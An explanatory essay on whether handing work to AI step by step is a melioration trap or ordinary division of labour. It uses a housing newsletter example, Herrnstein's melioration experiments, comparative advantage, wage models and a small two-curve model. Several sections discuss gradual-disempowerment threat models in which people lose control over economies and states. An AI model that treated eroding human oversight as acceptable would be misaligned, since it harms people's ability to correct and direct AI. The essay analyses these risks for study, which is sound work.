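# When step-by-step delegation to AI is a trap and when it is useful specialization

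## What is stepwise delegation to AI, and why might it be a trap?

Stepwise delegation to AI means handing work to AI systems one task at a time, until a person or an organisation relies on them for most of what it does without ever having decided to. The subject draws on economic research into what happens when one party acts for another, and on psychological research into series of small decisions that people come to regret. Some people who work on AI safety worry that humans could gradually lose control this way. Others see it as a small extension of the ordinary division of labour.

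Suppose three people write the monthly newsletter of a housing association. In January they let an AI system produce the first drafts, because drafting takes two days and the AI's drafts are decent. They still check every line. By summer they have found so few errors that checking feels like a waste of an afternoon, so they have an AI system do that too, and only skim the newsletter themselves. In the autumn one of them notices that the system, which has access to all the tenants' emails, suggests better topics than the Monday meeting does, and they stop holding the meeting. Each change saved time, and none of them made that month's newsletter worse. Nobody proposed that AI should run the newsletter, and if someone had in January, the three would probably have said no.

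Something like the first part of this has happened at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Inc. Russia, a product design team there used to write short texts for the website and the greetings in the Claude app. In the spring of 2026 the team handed that writing to AI and began writing prompts and evaluation tests for the model instead. The designers no longer did the drafting, but they still had a part in judging the results. Much of the disagreement is about whether teams tend to stop at that point or go on to the stage the newsletter story reaches in autumn.

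### Delegation, and how much of it there is

To delegate is to give someone else a task or decision that one could have kept, as a homeowner does when hiring a builder. The homeowner is the principal, the person the work is for, and the builder is the agent or delegate. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organisational decisions, borrows a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. By the autumn the newsletter team still has all the formal authority, since it can veto any topic, but much of the real authority has moved to the AI. The paper also points out that the classic theories of delegation assume an organisation can always revise what it has handed over.

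The delegation share, written *x*, is the fraction of a class of tasks that a person or organisation hands to AI, from 0 to 1. A team that lets AI draft 15 of its 20 monthly items has *x* = 0.75 for drafting but may have *x* = 0 for checking, so a single *x* for a whole job makes little sense.

The available measures only approximate *x*. In the United States, generative AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Assisted hours also include work that wasn't delegated, such as when someone asks a chatbot for a synonym. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming built the series from a nationally representative survey of working-age adults, so it relies on workers' memories rather than AI companies' accounts of their own products. In the same quarter, 39.2% of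 employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use the tools in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of the workers do.

A poll by the research organisation Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos comes closer to measuring real handovers. Ipsos (2026) surveyed a probability sample of US adults in July, and one in five workers said that AI now does all or most of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Because these tasks were already delegated, giving them to AI need not reduce the delegator's practice, although it may reduce the coworker's.

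Anthropic itself is at the other extreme. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents (systems that carry out many-step jobs on their own) worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express's coverage of the study. Anthropic was measuring its own staff using its own product, and an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, so the ratio does not translate into a value of *x*. It does show how far a willing organisation can take delegation within a year or so.

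### A cost that falls on one's later self

An externality is an effect of a person's choice that falls on other people and not on the person choosing. For example, a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing, and the owner pays nothing for it. An internality is an effect of a person's choice on their own later payoffs that they ignore or underweigh. It can be negative, as when smoking damages a person's lungs, or positive, as when someone walks to work to save the fare and unintentionally gets fitter.

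*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) explains the negative kind with a diner who lives on hamburger and caviar, both free. Hamburger is always equally good. Caviar is better, but the diner enjoys it less after eating a lot of it recently. A sensible diner rations caviar, stopping while it still tastes better than hamburger. A diner who compares only tonight's two plates keeps choosing caviar until it is no better than hamburger, and having caviar available no longer adds any pleasure.

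A diner who picks the more enjoyable dish at each meal can lose all the benefit of having caviar available. Suppose hamburger always gives 5 units of pleasure, while caviar gives 10 if the diner has had none lately and one unit less for every tenth of recent meals that were caviar. The diner picks caviar whenever it gives more than 5, so caviar ends up being half of all meals and gives only 5 as well. The average meal is then worth 5, the same as eating only hamburger. A diner who limited caviar to a quarter of meals would get 7.5 from each of those and 5 from the rest, for an average of about 5.6.

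The first diner meliorates, which means choosing whatever is most rewarding at the moment and ignoring how the choice changes later rewards. Herrnstein and colleagues write equations for the two diners that differ by a single term, the effect of today's caviar on tomorrow's enjoyment, and multiply that term by a weight *μ*. At *μ* = 1 the diner counts the effect in full and maximizes, and at *μ* = 0 the diner meliorates. Real people may fall anywhere between.

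People do behave like this, at least in a laboratory. Herrnstein and colleagues recount a 1986 experiment in which 17 people had ten minutes to press either of two keys, earning two cents per press. They had to wait after each press. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew longer as key 1's share of the last ten presses rose. Pressing key 1 therefore saved two seconds immediately but lengthened later waits. The best plan was to press key 2 every time, and always pressing key 1 would earn only 67% as much. Nobody followed that plan. All but one of the 17 pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40% of them pressed it at least nine times in ten.

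The experimenters had not told these people how the waits worked, which explains part of the failure. But in later experiments by Herrnstein and colleagues, explicit instructions on how to earn the most reduced the habit but did not eliminate it. They suggest that people may not see the later cost, or may see it and find the immediate gain too attractive. They also say that melioration does not work as a general theory of human choice, since plenty of people skip lunch to enjoy dinner or stay off drugs for fear of addiction. Results from a ten-minute game played for cents also may not apply to a working life.

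A primrose path is a sequence of choices, each the better one when made, that ends in a state worse than the start or than another reachable state. The caviar eater's path barely qualifies, because it ends no worse than the all-hamburger diet but worse than the rationed one. Herrnstein and colleagues describe a more harmful case, the workaholic. Extra hours at the office make evenings at home less pleasant, so work looks better by comparison and the workaholic puts in still more hours. *Review of Heyman's Addiction* (Kurti and Dallery, 2012) discusses a controversial attempt to explain addiction in a similar way, as a series of voluntary choices.

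In each of these cases, nobody faces the whole choice at once. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, observe that people's complaints about their own conduct tend to involve choices spread over time, such as how much they exercise, save, eat and work. Handing tasks to AI is also a choice of this kind. The newsletter team decided many times whether to spend a particular afternoon checking, but never chose between two ways of running a newsletter.

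The most likely hidden harm in such a series, if there is one, is deskilling, which means losing the ability to do something unaided through lack of practice. A driver who has followed spoken directions for ten years may no longer find the way across town without them. Some engineers at Anthropic have told the company that they fear losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. One said that "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something." These comments don't measure whether the engineers' skills have declined.

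### Two views of the same steps

On the first view, step-by-step delegation is nothing unusual. People have always handed tasks to whoever does them better, and most have lost the matching skills, such as growing their own food, without regret. Beneficial specialization means giving up a task and the skill for it, and being better off in the long run as a result. An accountant who has forgotten long division is an example. The newsletter team can now spend its afternoons with tenants. Those who hold this view can point to how people use AI at work today. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, which the company calls a "division of labor". People who knew their field also got more out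 of the tool than novices did, so knowledge is still useful when people delegate. Google's study of its own AI services, summarised in Kumari's *Google study finds workplace AI acting more as assistant than replacement*, found that fewer than 10% of interactions automated a task completely. Heavy delegators also seem content. Among some 9,700 Claude users, not a representative group, Anthropic (2026) found that those who handed over whole tasks most often were the most hopeful about their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work.

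On the second view, the path is dangerous because each step is comfortable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes people losing control through small, apparently sensible decisions that each save time or money. Once AI sets the pace of an operation, people need more AI to keep up with it, and eventually they cannot remove it from their markets and infrastructure without risking collapse, much as nobody can switch off the power grid. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, gives this worry its usual name, which refers to the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of power. One example is a state that lives on taxes from AI profits instead of taxes on its citizens' labour, and so has little reason to care whether those citizens have a say. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026)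 adds that people could lose the ability to set goals as well as the ability to reach them. In the newsletter story, that is the step from checking to choosing topics.

Stepwise delegation may be a trap even when every AI system involved is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its user or principal wants. An intent-aligned system asked to shorten an article tries to shorten it, and does not slip in praise for its maker. In the newsletter story, the Monday meeting would still have lapsed even if every system had been intent-aligned.

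Both camps can agree on every step the team took. Using AI to write drafts in January was a good idea, and given what the team knew, skimming in the summer was too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that each delegation may be reasonable while together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. A believer in specialization can accept that this is possible but deny that it is happening. Showing again that a handover saved time therefore does little to resolve the disagreement. The two camps disagree about where the steps lead, and whether people who got there would be worse off than when they started, or than if they had stopped earlier.

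### What could make the end state regrettable

People who overlook how delegating to AI harms them might continue past the point where it benefits them, as the diner did with caviar. This worry doesn't apply if AI users keep their skills, or if they fully take the loss into account when deciding whether to delegate.

People who delegate step by step may also lose the ability to judge the delegate, which involves specifying the work, noticing when it is done badly, and acting on what they notice. A homeowner who cannot wire a house can still see that the lights do not come on and call a different electrician. Someone without that ability could be heading for a bad outcome and have no way to find out. People may lose this ability even if they keep their skills, simply because there is too much work to check. Wilmers and colleagues report that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need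 half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

Irreversibility might matter because a mistake that people can undo does harm only until they undo it. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". A family that rents for a year in a strange town before buying a house is paying for option value, and a newsletter team that writes one issue a year by hand puts in extra work for the same reason. For whole societies, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence over the decisions that matter and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation does not meet that standard.

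## How good is the case that delegating to AI is ordinary division of labour?

Hardly anyone who buys bread could grow the wheat, and few people mind depending on farmers for it. People who think of AI as one more supplier start from facts like this, and they can draw on 250 years of economics and a well-known argument in philosophy. Their case is strong, and it is probably right for most of what people hand to AI today. It is weakest on whether the dependence is mutual, as it is between farmers and their customers.

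### What people gain by not doing everything themselves

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a chapter, *Of the Division of Labor*, that describes a small pin factory he had seen. Making a pin took about eighteen operations. One man drew the wire, another straightened it, another cut it, and since there were only ten men, some of them did two or three jobs. They were poor and badly equipped, but together they could make more than 48,000 pins in a day, or 4,800 per man. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not make twenty pins in a day, and perhaps not even one. By his figures, dividing the work made each man at least 240 times as productive.

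Smith gave three reasons. People get fast at whatever they do all day, so boys who had only ever made nails could each turn out 2,300 a day, while an ordinary blacksmith new to nails made two or three hundred bad ones. They lose no time switching between jobs. And a person who thinks about one operation all day may find a machine to do it. Smith tells of a boy employed to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, who tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine so that the valve would work by itself and he could play with his friends. Smith counted this among the greatest improvements made to the engine.

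The newsletter team is in much the same position as the boy. With more time for tenants, its three members presumably get better at helping them. This gain would be the same if a fourth colleague wrote the drafts instead of a machine.

Smith also listed the people who helped make a labourer's rough woollen coat. They included the shepherd, the dyer, the spinner and the weaver, as well as the sailors who fetched the dyes and the miners who dug the ore for the shepherd's shears. None of them could have made the coat alone, but they didn't need to, because each produced more of something than he could use and exchanged the rest.

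Economists use the idea of comparative advantage to argue that people would still have something to exchange with an AI system that did everything better than they do. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than someone else would, even if the other person is better at it. Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

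Noah Smith's other example is a doctor. Suppose that one unit of computing power, running an AI doctor for an hour, produces $1,000 worth of care, while a human doctor produces $200 worth. The same unit could instead produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If we also assume that the human would produce only $10 worth of engineering in an hour, they produce a total of $1,010 when the AI sees the patient and the human does the engineering, and $2,200 when they swap. It therefore makes economic sense to leave the patient to the human, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

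This arithmetic supports most of the newsletter team's handovers, but it holds everyone's abilities fixed. In the example, the human doctor's work is worth $200 an hour however long she goes without seeing a patient. The team can use comparative advantage to work out who should draft this month's issue, but not how well they will write next year if they stop drafting now.

### Relying on what other people know

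People depend on others for their beliefs as well as for pins and newsletters, though some may feel that people should do their own thinking. The philosopher John Hardwig begins *Epistemic dependence* (1985) by listing things he believes without having any evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He calls the list "virtually endless". Almassi (2007) explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs, but that nobody has the time or the intellect to collect it for all of them.

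Hardwig still considers his beliefs reasonable. A patient can rationally believe a diagnosis if she has good reason to think her doctor has good reasons for it, even if she would not understand those reasons. If she insisted on working everything out for herself, she would believe more false things, because she would be worse at it than the doctor.

So accepting an AI system's explanation of tenancy law is nothing new, since most people would have accepted a lawyer's. Hardwig shows that relying on someone else's knowledge is not a failing in itself, but his argument only works for someone who already has good reason to trust the expert. Patients can rely on medical licences, second opinions and the knowledge that other doctors would notice a fraud. AI users often have little more than their own experience of answers that seemed fine.

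Worries about lost mental skills have also often been wrong, and the most famous of them is in Plato's *Phaedrus*. Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus objects that people will stop exercising their memories and rely on marks on a page, and that they will only seem wise, having read a great deal without being taught. He was probably right that memories would weaken, since few readers today could recite a long poem. But he badly overestimated the harm, because writing gave people access to far more than anyone could remember.

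This is some evidence against alarm about AI, because it shows that people can correctly predict the loss of a skill and still be wrong that anyone will regret it. But writing left much of the thinking to the reader, who had to decide which book to open and what to make of it. Socrates complains that a written text gives the same answer whatever one asks it. A chatbot's answer depends on the question, so people can ask it to do things that readers never asked books to do.

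### What makes it safe not to grow food

People who cannot grow food depend on others to eat, but they are right not to worry much, because several features of the food trade protect them. AI users have some of the same protections.

The comparison with food mostly holds for choice of supplier. A customer who dislikes one baker's bread can go to another, and AI users can switch too. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others sell competing assistants, and some developers publish models that anyone with suitable hardware can run. The newsletter team could probably switch in a week. But rival systems may share blind spots if developers train them on similar text in similar ways, so asking a second AI may add less than asking a second doctor.

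Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put firms under heavy pressure to let AI systems make decisions about investment and supply, because a firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower than one that doesn't. A household can keep a vegetable patch without going bankrupt, but competitors may undercut a company that keeps its people in practice.

Food buyers can also judge much of a food's quality by eating it, and inspectors test for problems that nobody can taste. AI users have this protection for only some tasks. The newsletter team can see that a draft reads badly, but they can't tell just by reading it that the date for the boiler inspection is wrong.

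When a family stops growing its own vegetables, farmers still grow them, so somebody keeps the skill. Later in his book, Adam Smith compared societies with and without a fine division of labour. Where everyone does much the same work, everyone knows a fair amount and hardly anyone knows a lot. Where people specialize, each person does a narrower range of work, but the society as a whole does a much wider range. The family's choice fits this pattern because the farmer becomes a better farmer, whereas no other person becomes a better writer when the newsletter team gives up drafting.

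Plenty of people can still write a newsletter because they learned to write before AI could do it for them, so for now AI users have this protection too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so training could stop before AI can do the work well.

Farmers also depend on their customers, both for money and for work such as mending tractors and teaching their children. AI companies currently depend on people in a similar way, for revenue and for the work of human engineers, builders and electricians. This dependence is a sound protection today, but better AI would weaken it more than any of the other protections.

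Finally, people who don't grow food have time for other work that somebody values, and so far this has gone well. Noah Smith notes that almost everyone once did the same few farm tasks, and people now do a much wider variety of work despite centuries of automation. The median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith is less optimistic about how specialized work affects workers. He describes a man who spends his life on a few simple operations. Because the man never has to solve a problem, he loses the habit of trying and becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become." He can no longer hold a sensible conversation or judge many of the ordinary duties of private life, let alone the interests of his country. Smith thought this would happen to most working people in every advanced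 society unless the government "takes some pains to prevent it."

This passage counts against citing the pin factory as proof that people can safely hand over whatever they like. Adam Smith believed that the same division of labour could ruin a worker's judgement, and that the worker would not prevent it on his own. But he offered no measurements, and his prediction never had a clean test, because the countries that divided labour most finely also came to send nearly all their children to school.

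AI might take over repetitive operations and leave people the varied work that Smith thought they needed. Or it might give them a new kind of repetitive work, like that of Smith's pin-makers, in which they spend the day reading and approving suggestions. In the coding sessions that Anthropic studied, people still made most of the decisions about what to do, which is encouraging.

### An assistant with no natural limit

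One user of an AI assistant described that second possibility in 2026. Tired after work, the user had asked the assistant on their phone where to eat, gone where it suggested, and enjoyed the meal. Later that week the user tried to list the decisions they had made themselves and could not separate them from the ones they had merely approved. The assistant had chosen the restaurant, helped pick between two vendors' quotes, and rephrased an email.

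The user thinks this habit reinforces itself. Each good suggestion makes the assistant look more reliable and makes using one's own judgement seem less worth the effort. The user therefore asks more often, practises less, and has more reason to ask the next time. This happens because the advice is good; people annoyed by a bad assistant would keep exercising their own judgement.

The user then gives a strong version of the objection. People constantly hand decisions to maps, calculators, doctors and friends who know about wine. Nobody grieves over being unable to read a paper map, and someone who stops agonizing about dinner may have more energy for choices that matter. The user mostly accepts this, but has two reservations.

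One difference is that a paper map's errors are easy to notice, because its owner ends up in the wrong town, whereas a good assistant's mistakes are seldom so obvious. The other is how much a person can hand over. Someone who uses a calculator for everything it can do gives up only arithmetic. A general assistant can answer the question "What should I do here?", which covers most of what people mean by judgement, so there is no obvious point at which the person has to take over.

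The difference between calculators and AI is real, and *Gradual Disempowerment* draws the same contrast. Calculators automated arithmetic, but people still had to understand when to multiply and why. AI systems can increasingly do the calculation and also work out which calculation is needed. An accountant who forgets long division keeps the skills that make her an accountant, but it is harder to say what someone would keep after handing over their decisions.

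Even so, people can still limit what they ask of a tool that has no limit of its own. They have always been able to ask a parent or a priest about anything, and most still make up their own minds about most things. But human advisers get tired, go to bed or charge by the hour, whereas an AI assistant is available at midnight and costs almost nothing to ask again, so the limit has to come from the user. The user in this case tries to write a first draft of any important decision before asking the AI, but admits to failing often.

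They were about 80% confident that successful delegation leads to more delegation, having watched it happen in their own week. They gave about a 40% chance that this adds up to lasting disempowerment rather than ordinary, beneficial offloading. One person's week is weak evidence for either number, but they set out to describe the danger and still thought beneficial offloading was more likely.

### When only one side needs the other

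Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy. The institutions also cannot run without people's work and thought, so they have a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more than it seems to, because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people's work and thought.

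Their example is a cup of coffee, which a customer can reliably buy because farmers, shippers and baristas all want to earn money. She can pay them because she does useful work herself. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so the economy is largely people working for one another. If AI did the work at every stage, somebody could still produce the coffee, but the customer would have lost her usual way of paying for it.

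States have needed people too, as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why governments built schools and extended political rights, since a modern economy needs educated workers and soldiers in a mass army fight better if they have something to fight for. They think even autocracies have faced this pressure, citing South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their rulers began investing in education and the rule of law. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025.

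Dependence is one-sided when one party needs another who could easily do without them. A farmer and a shopper depend on each other, but a dog depends on its owner much more than the owner depends on the dog. Many dogs live very well because their owners are kind or the law forbids cruelty, but a dog whose owner stops caring has nothing to bargain with.

Some people who share the worry disagree about how being needed protects people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that paying taxes is what makes governments listen. He puts more weight on what people can do if a government treats them badly enough, such as striking, rebelling, or not being there to do the work. He thinks people lose that power once AI can do the work, whoever pays the taxes.

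History fits the argument only partly. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour badly and treated them terribly, so being useful is not enough unless people can also withhold their work. And modern states spend heavily on people whose labour they do not need, including pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Working voters support pensions partly because they expect to grow old, but self-interest probably does not explain all of this spending, since people also look after others out of sympathy and habit.

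The argument also depends on AI replacing people in nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people were still needed for a third of the work, those workers could still halt the economy by stopping work.

A more hopeful reply is that people will own the AI systems. They would then receive the profits and could live as retired people do now, on property that the law protects. Mowshowitz thinks the economist Tyler Cowen assumes something like this. He thinks the assumption is wrong because many people will set AI systems up to run on their own if those systems earn more that way.

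Duvenaud argues instead that owners can lose their position too. He told Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to other people. This example is less frightening than he intends, because by his own account the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, in a country that had become much richer. He also concedes that people might keep a small share of an AI economy forever, and that he has no decisive argument against this. But he fears that in the longer run, once land or energy runs short, it may come to look selfish for a few people to use an acre of ground to live on.

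### Would human work still pay?

A person can have a comparative advantage and still earn next to nothing. This weakens the argument that people's dependence on the owners of AI can never become completely one-sided because the owners will always gain by leaving some work to people. In the forum discussion *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one participant observes that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce the most, not what anyone gets paid. About a fifth of the people in Africa are undernourished today, even though they all have a comparative advantage in something.

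Noah Smith uses horses to illustrate a limit to his own argument. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but after the car arrived, people had better uses for the city land that stables took up and the hours they spent looking after horses, so they kept far fewer of them. Smith's optimism about human work depends on AI being limited by something human workers don't need. That could be computing power, which a human doctor doesn't use. But everyone needs energy, and AI owners might bid up its price until other people cannot afford food. He expects governments to step in before that happens, and favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

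In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) models wages under artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing power, and he assumes that computing power grows without limit. In his model, some work is a bottleneck, so the economy can keep growing only if there is more and more of it. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without any more of it.

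One might expect AI to take some of the bottleneck work and leave people the rest, as comparative advantage seems to recommend. Restrepo shows why this would not last. The AI part would grow every year along with the supply of computing power, while the human part would stay the same size and hold everything else back. It would soon be worth using AI for the human part as well. People could go on doing bottleneck work alongside AI, and some supplementary work might remain entirely human, but no employer would have to pay more for a person than it would cost to replace them:

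wage ≤ (computing power needed to do the person's work) × (price of computing power)

The doctor example shows how this limit works. The human doctor produces a fifth as much care in an hour as one unit of computing power, so a fifth of a unit can replace her. If a unit can earn $2,000 in engineering, replacing her costs $400, which nobody will pay for a $200 appointment. But if computing power becomes so plentiful that an extra unit earns only $500 elsewhere, replacing her costs $100, and she can charge no more than that. Noah Smith doubts this would happen, because he expects a richer world to find ever more valuable uses for AI, which would keep its price up. In Restrepo's model, that price settles at a fixed level, so wages stop rising while the economy keeps growing.

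Workers' share of total income therefore shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, that all the world's computers together could do about 10²¹, and that they might one day do 10⁵⁴. On these figures, people still have thousands of times more processing power than computers, but in the far future they would have less than one part in a trillion trillion of the total. The far-future estimate is wildly speculative, but the result depends only on computing power continuing to grow while the number of workers doesn't.

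Restrepo also argues that workers' total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, although some workers would gain and others would lose. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to, so an efficient market could not pay them less than that outside the zone. The argument works if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the people in the zone also needed land and energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them, and total wages could fall below their earlier level.

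Scarce land is exactly what troubles Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

The wage is the extra output from one more worker, and an AI system that can do any job counts as a worker. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *n* while land stays fixed, the formula multiplies the wage by *n*⁻ᶜ. If *c* is 0.1, a tenfold expansion cuts wages by about a fifth, and a millionfold expansion cuts them by three quarters. Better technology pushes wages back up, and Barnett thinks it could stay ahead for many years. He argues that it cannot do so forever, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which he does not believe is physically possible.

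In the past, hunger put a floor under wages, because when pay fell too low, workers died and labour became scarcer, which pushed pay back up. AI workers would remove that floor if running them cost less than feeding a person. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but he says these are guesses, and they don't come from the formula.

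In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also question his optimism about workers. They note that he compares full automation with none, while real workers would be moving from today's partial automation. They point to evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth. But they think the change could be slow. They cite an estimate that, for some visual tasks computers can already do, employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

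The near-term projections don't show anything like starvation. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI makes the economy 32% larger by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, wages in office and other thinking jobs end up 11.5% lower, and wages elsewhere grow faster. These are scenarios, not forecasts, from a company that sells AI, and even the most extreme one is far from a world in which AI does everything.

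So human work may go on paying a living wage for a long time, though this isn't guaranteed. Even then, the dependence would not be mutual. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, whereas in his AGI world nobody would miss them. Comparative advantage can give people an income, but not the bargaining power that comes with being hard to replace. A worker in that world might earn more than her grandmother did and still gain nothing by going on strike.

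Most of the income in such a world would go to whoever owned the computers. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Either plan would need a government willing to adopt it and to continue it once the government no longer needed its citizens' work. This is why Duvenaud wants people to improve their political institutions now, while governments and companies still need people.

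## How can the same drift towards AI end in a gain or in a loss?

Comparative advantage makes delegation look safe partly because it treats abilities as fixed. If abilities change with practice, two teams can hand over the same share of their work for the same reasons, and one can end up better off than before and the other worse off. A small model with two curves shows how this happens.

### Two curves and a missing term

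Suppose tenants rate every item in the newsletter. Let *S*(*x*) be the average rating of items the team writes itself, and *D*(*x*) the average rating of items it hands to AI, when the delegation share is *x*. Both are long-run values, meaning the ratings once the team's skills have settled at that share. The average for the whole newsletter is

*W*(*x*) = *x* *D*(*x*) + (1 − *x*) *S*(*x*)

A team that meliorates delegates more whenever *D* is higher than *S*, and stops when the two are equal or when it has nothing left to hand over. Whether a little more delegation really raises the average depends on the slope of *W*:

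*W*′ = (*D* − *S*) + [*x* *D*′ + (1 − *x*) *S*′]

*D*′ and *S*′ are the rates at which the two ratings change as delegation grows. The difference *D* − *S* is the direct gain from giving AI one more item. The part in square brackets is the internality, the effect on all the other items, which a meliorating team ignores. For example, if handing over one item leaves the team slightly less practiced, every item it still writes gets slightly worse.

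The weight *μ* from the caviar example, 0 for a meliorator and 1 for a maximizer, goes in front of this bracket. Herrnstein and colleagues call it an index of maximization. A team with index *μ* delegates more as long as

(*D* − *S*) + *μ* [*x* *D*′ + (1 − *x*) *S*′] > 0

Herrnstein and colleagues point out that *μ* makes no difference if the term it multiplies is zero. If the team's items always rated 10 and the AI's always rated 12, a meliorating team and a maximizing team would both hand over everything, and both would be right. People can therefore meliorate for years without harm if their choices have no significant internalities.

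### Notices, repair articles and quizzes

Case A is the newsletter's short notices about bin collections and meetings. The team's own notices rate 10 at first but get worse as it loses practice, so *S* = 10 − 6*x*. The AI's notices rate 12 however many it writes, so *D* = 12. Since *D* is always higher than *S*, the team drifts to full delegation. The average rating is 10 − 4*x* + 6*x*². It falls to 9.33 when the AI writes a third of the notices, because those the team still writes are getting worse. After that, the team's decline affects fewer and fewer notices, so the average recovers, passing 10 again at two thirds and reaching 12 at full delegation.

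Case B is a series of articles about repairs. The team's own articles get worse as before, so *S* is again 10 − 6*x*. But the AI writes a good repair article only if someone who knows the building briefs it well, and the team learns about the building partly by writing. As the team writes less, its briefs get vaguer and the AI's articles get worse too, so *D* is 12 − 5*x*. *D* is still always higher than *S*, so the team again drifts to full delegation, but now the average is 10 − 4*x* + *x*², which falls from 10 to 7. By then an article the team wrote itself would rate only 4, so the AI's article at 7 looks like a clear improvement, and the team sees no reason to go back.

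Case C, the monthly quiz, is another version of the caviar problem. The team doesn't get worse at writing quizzes, so *S* stays at 10. The AI's quizzes are cleverer, but they resemble one another and tenants tire of them, so *D* = 14 − 8*x*. The best share for the AI is a quarter, which gives an average of 10.5. A meliorating team keeps increasing the share until the AI's quizzes are no better than its own, which happens at one half. The average is then back to 10, and the team has lost the whole gain.

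| Delegation share | Notices (A) | Repair articles (B) | Quizzes (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9.66 | 9.61 | 10.32 |
| 0.25 | 9.38 | 9.06 | 10.5 |
| 0.33 | 9.33 | 8.78 | 10.44 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 8.25 | 10 (drift stops) |
| 1 | 12 | 7 | |

With the quizzes, even a team that counted only half the internality (*μ* = 0.5) would stop at a share of one third and keep almost nine tenths of the possible gain.

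Herrnstein and colleagues tested 16 people on a choice much like the quizzes. Each key press paid a coin whose value depended on how often the person had recently chosen each key. The best plan was to press the tempting key a third of the time, while a meliorator would press it about three quarters of the time. When the payoffs depended on the last six presses, people in their first session ended up about halfway between the best plan and melioration. When the payoffs depended on the last 20, people went almost three quarters of the way towards melioration. The difference between the two conditions disappeared in a second session, so practice helped. Skills at work usually change over thousands of choices, which should make the later loss harder to notice than it was in the laboratory, though the experiment can't provide a value of *μ* for real delegation.

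### Why skill loss does not settle it

The team loses the same amount of skill with the notices as with the repair articles. Its unaided work falls from 10 to 4 in both cases, so testing its writing skills would not reveal whether the outcome will be good or bad.

Early results are no better as a guide. If the team hands over a tenth of the work, the average at first rises to 10.2 in both cases, because the team's own skills are still fresh. Once those skills have settled, the average falls to 9.66 for the notices and 9.61 for the repair articles. The slope of the long-run average against the share of work handed over also starts at −4 in both cases.

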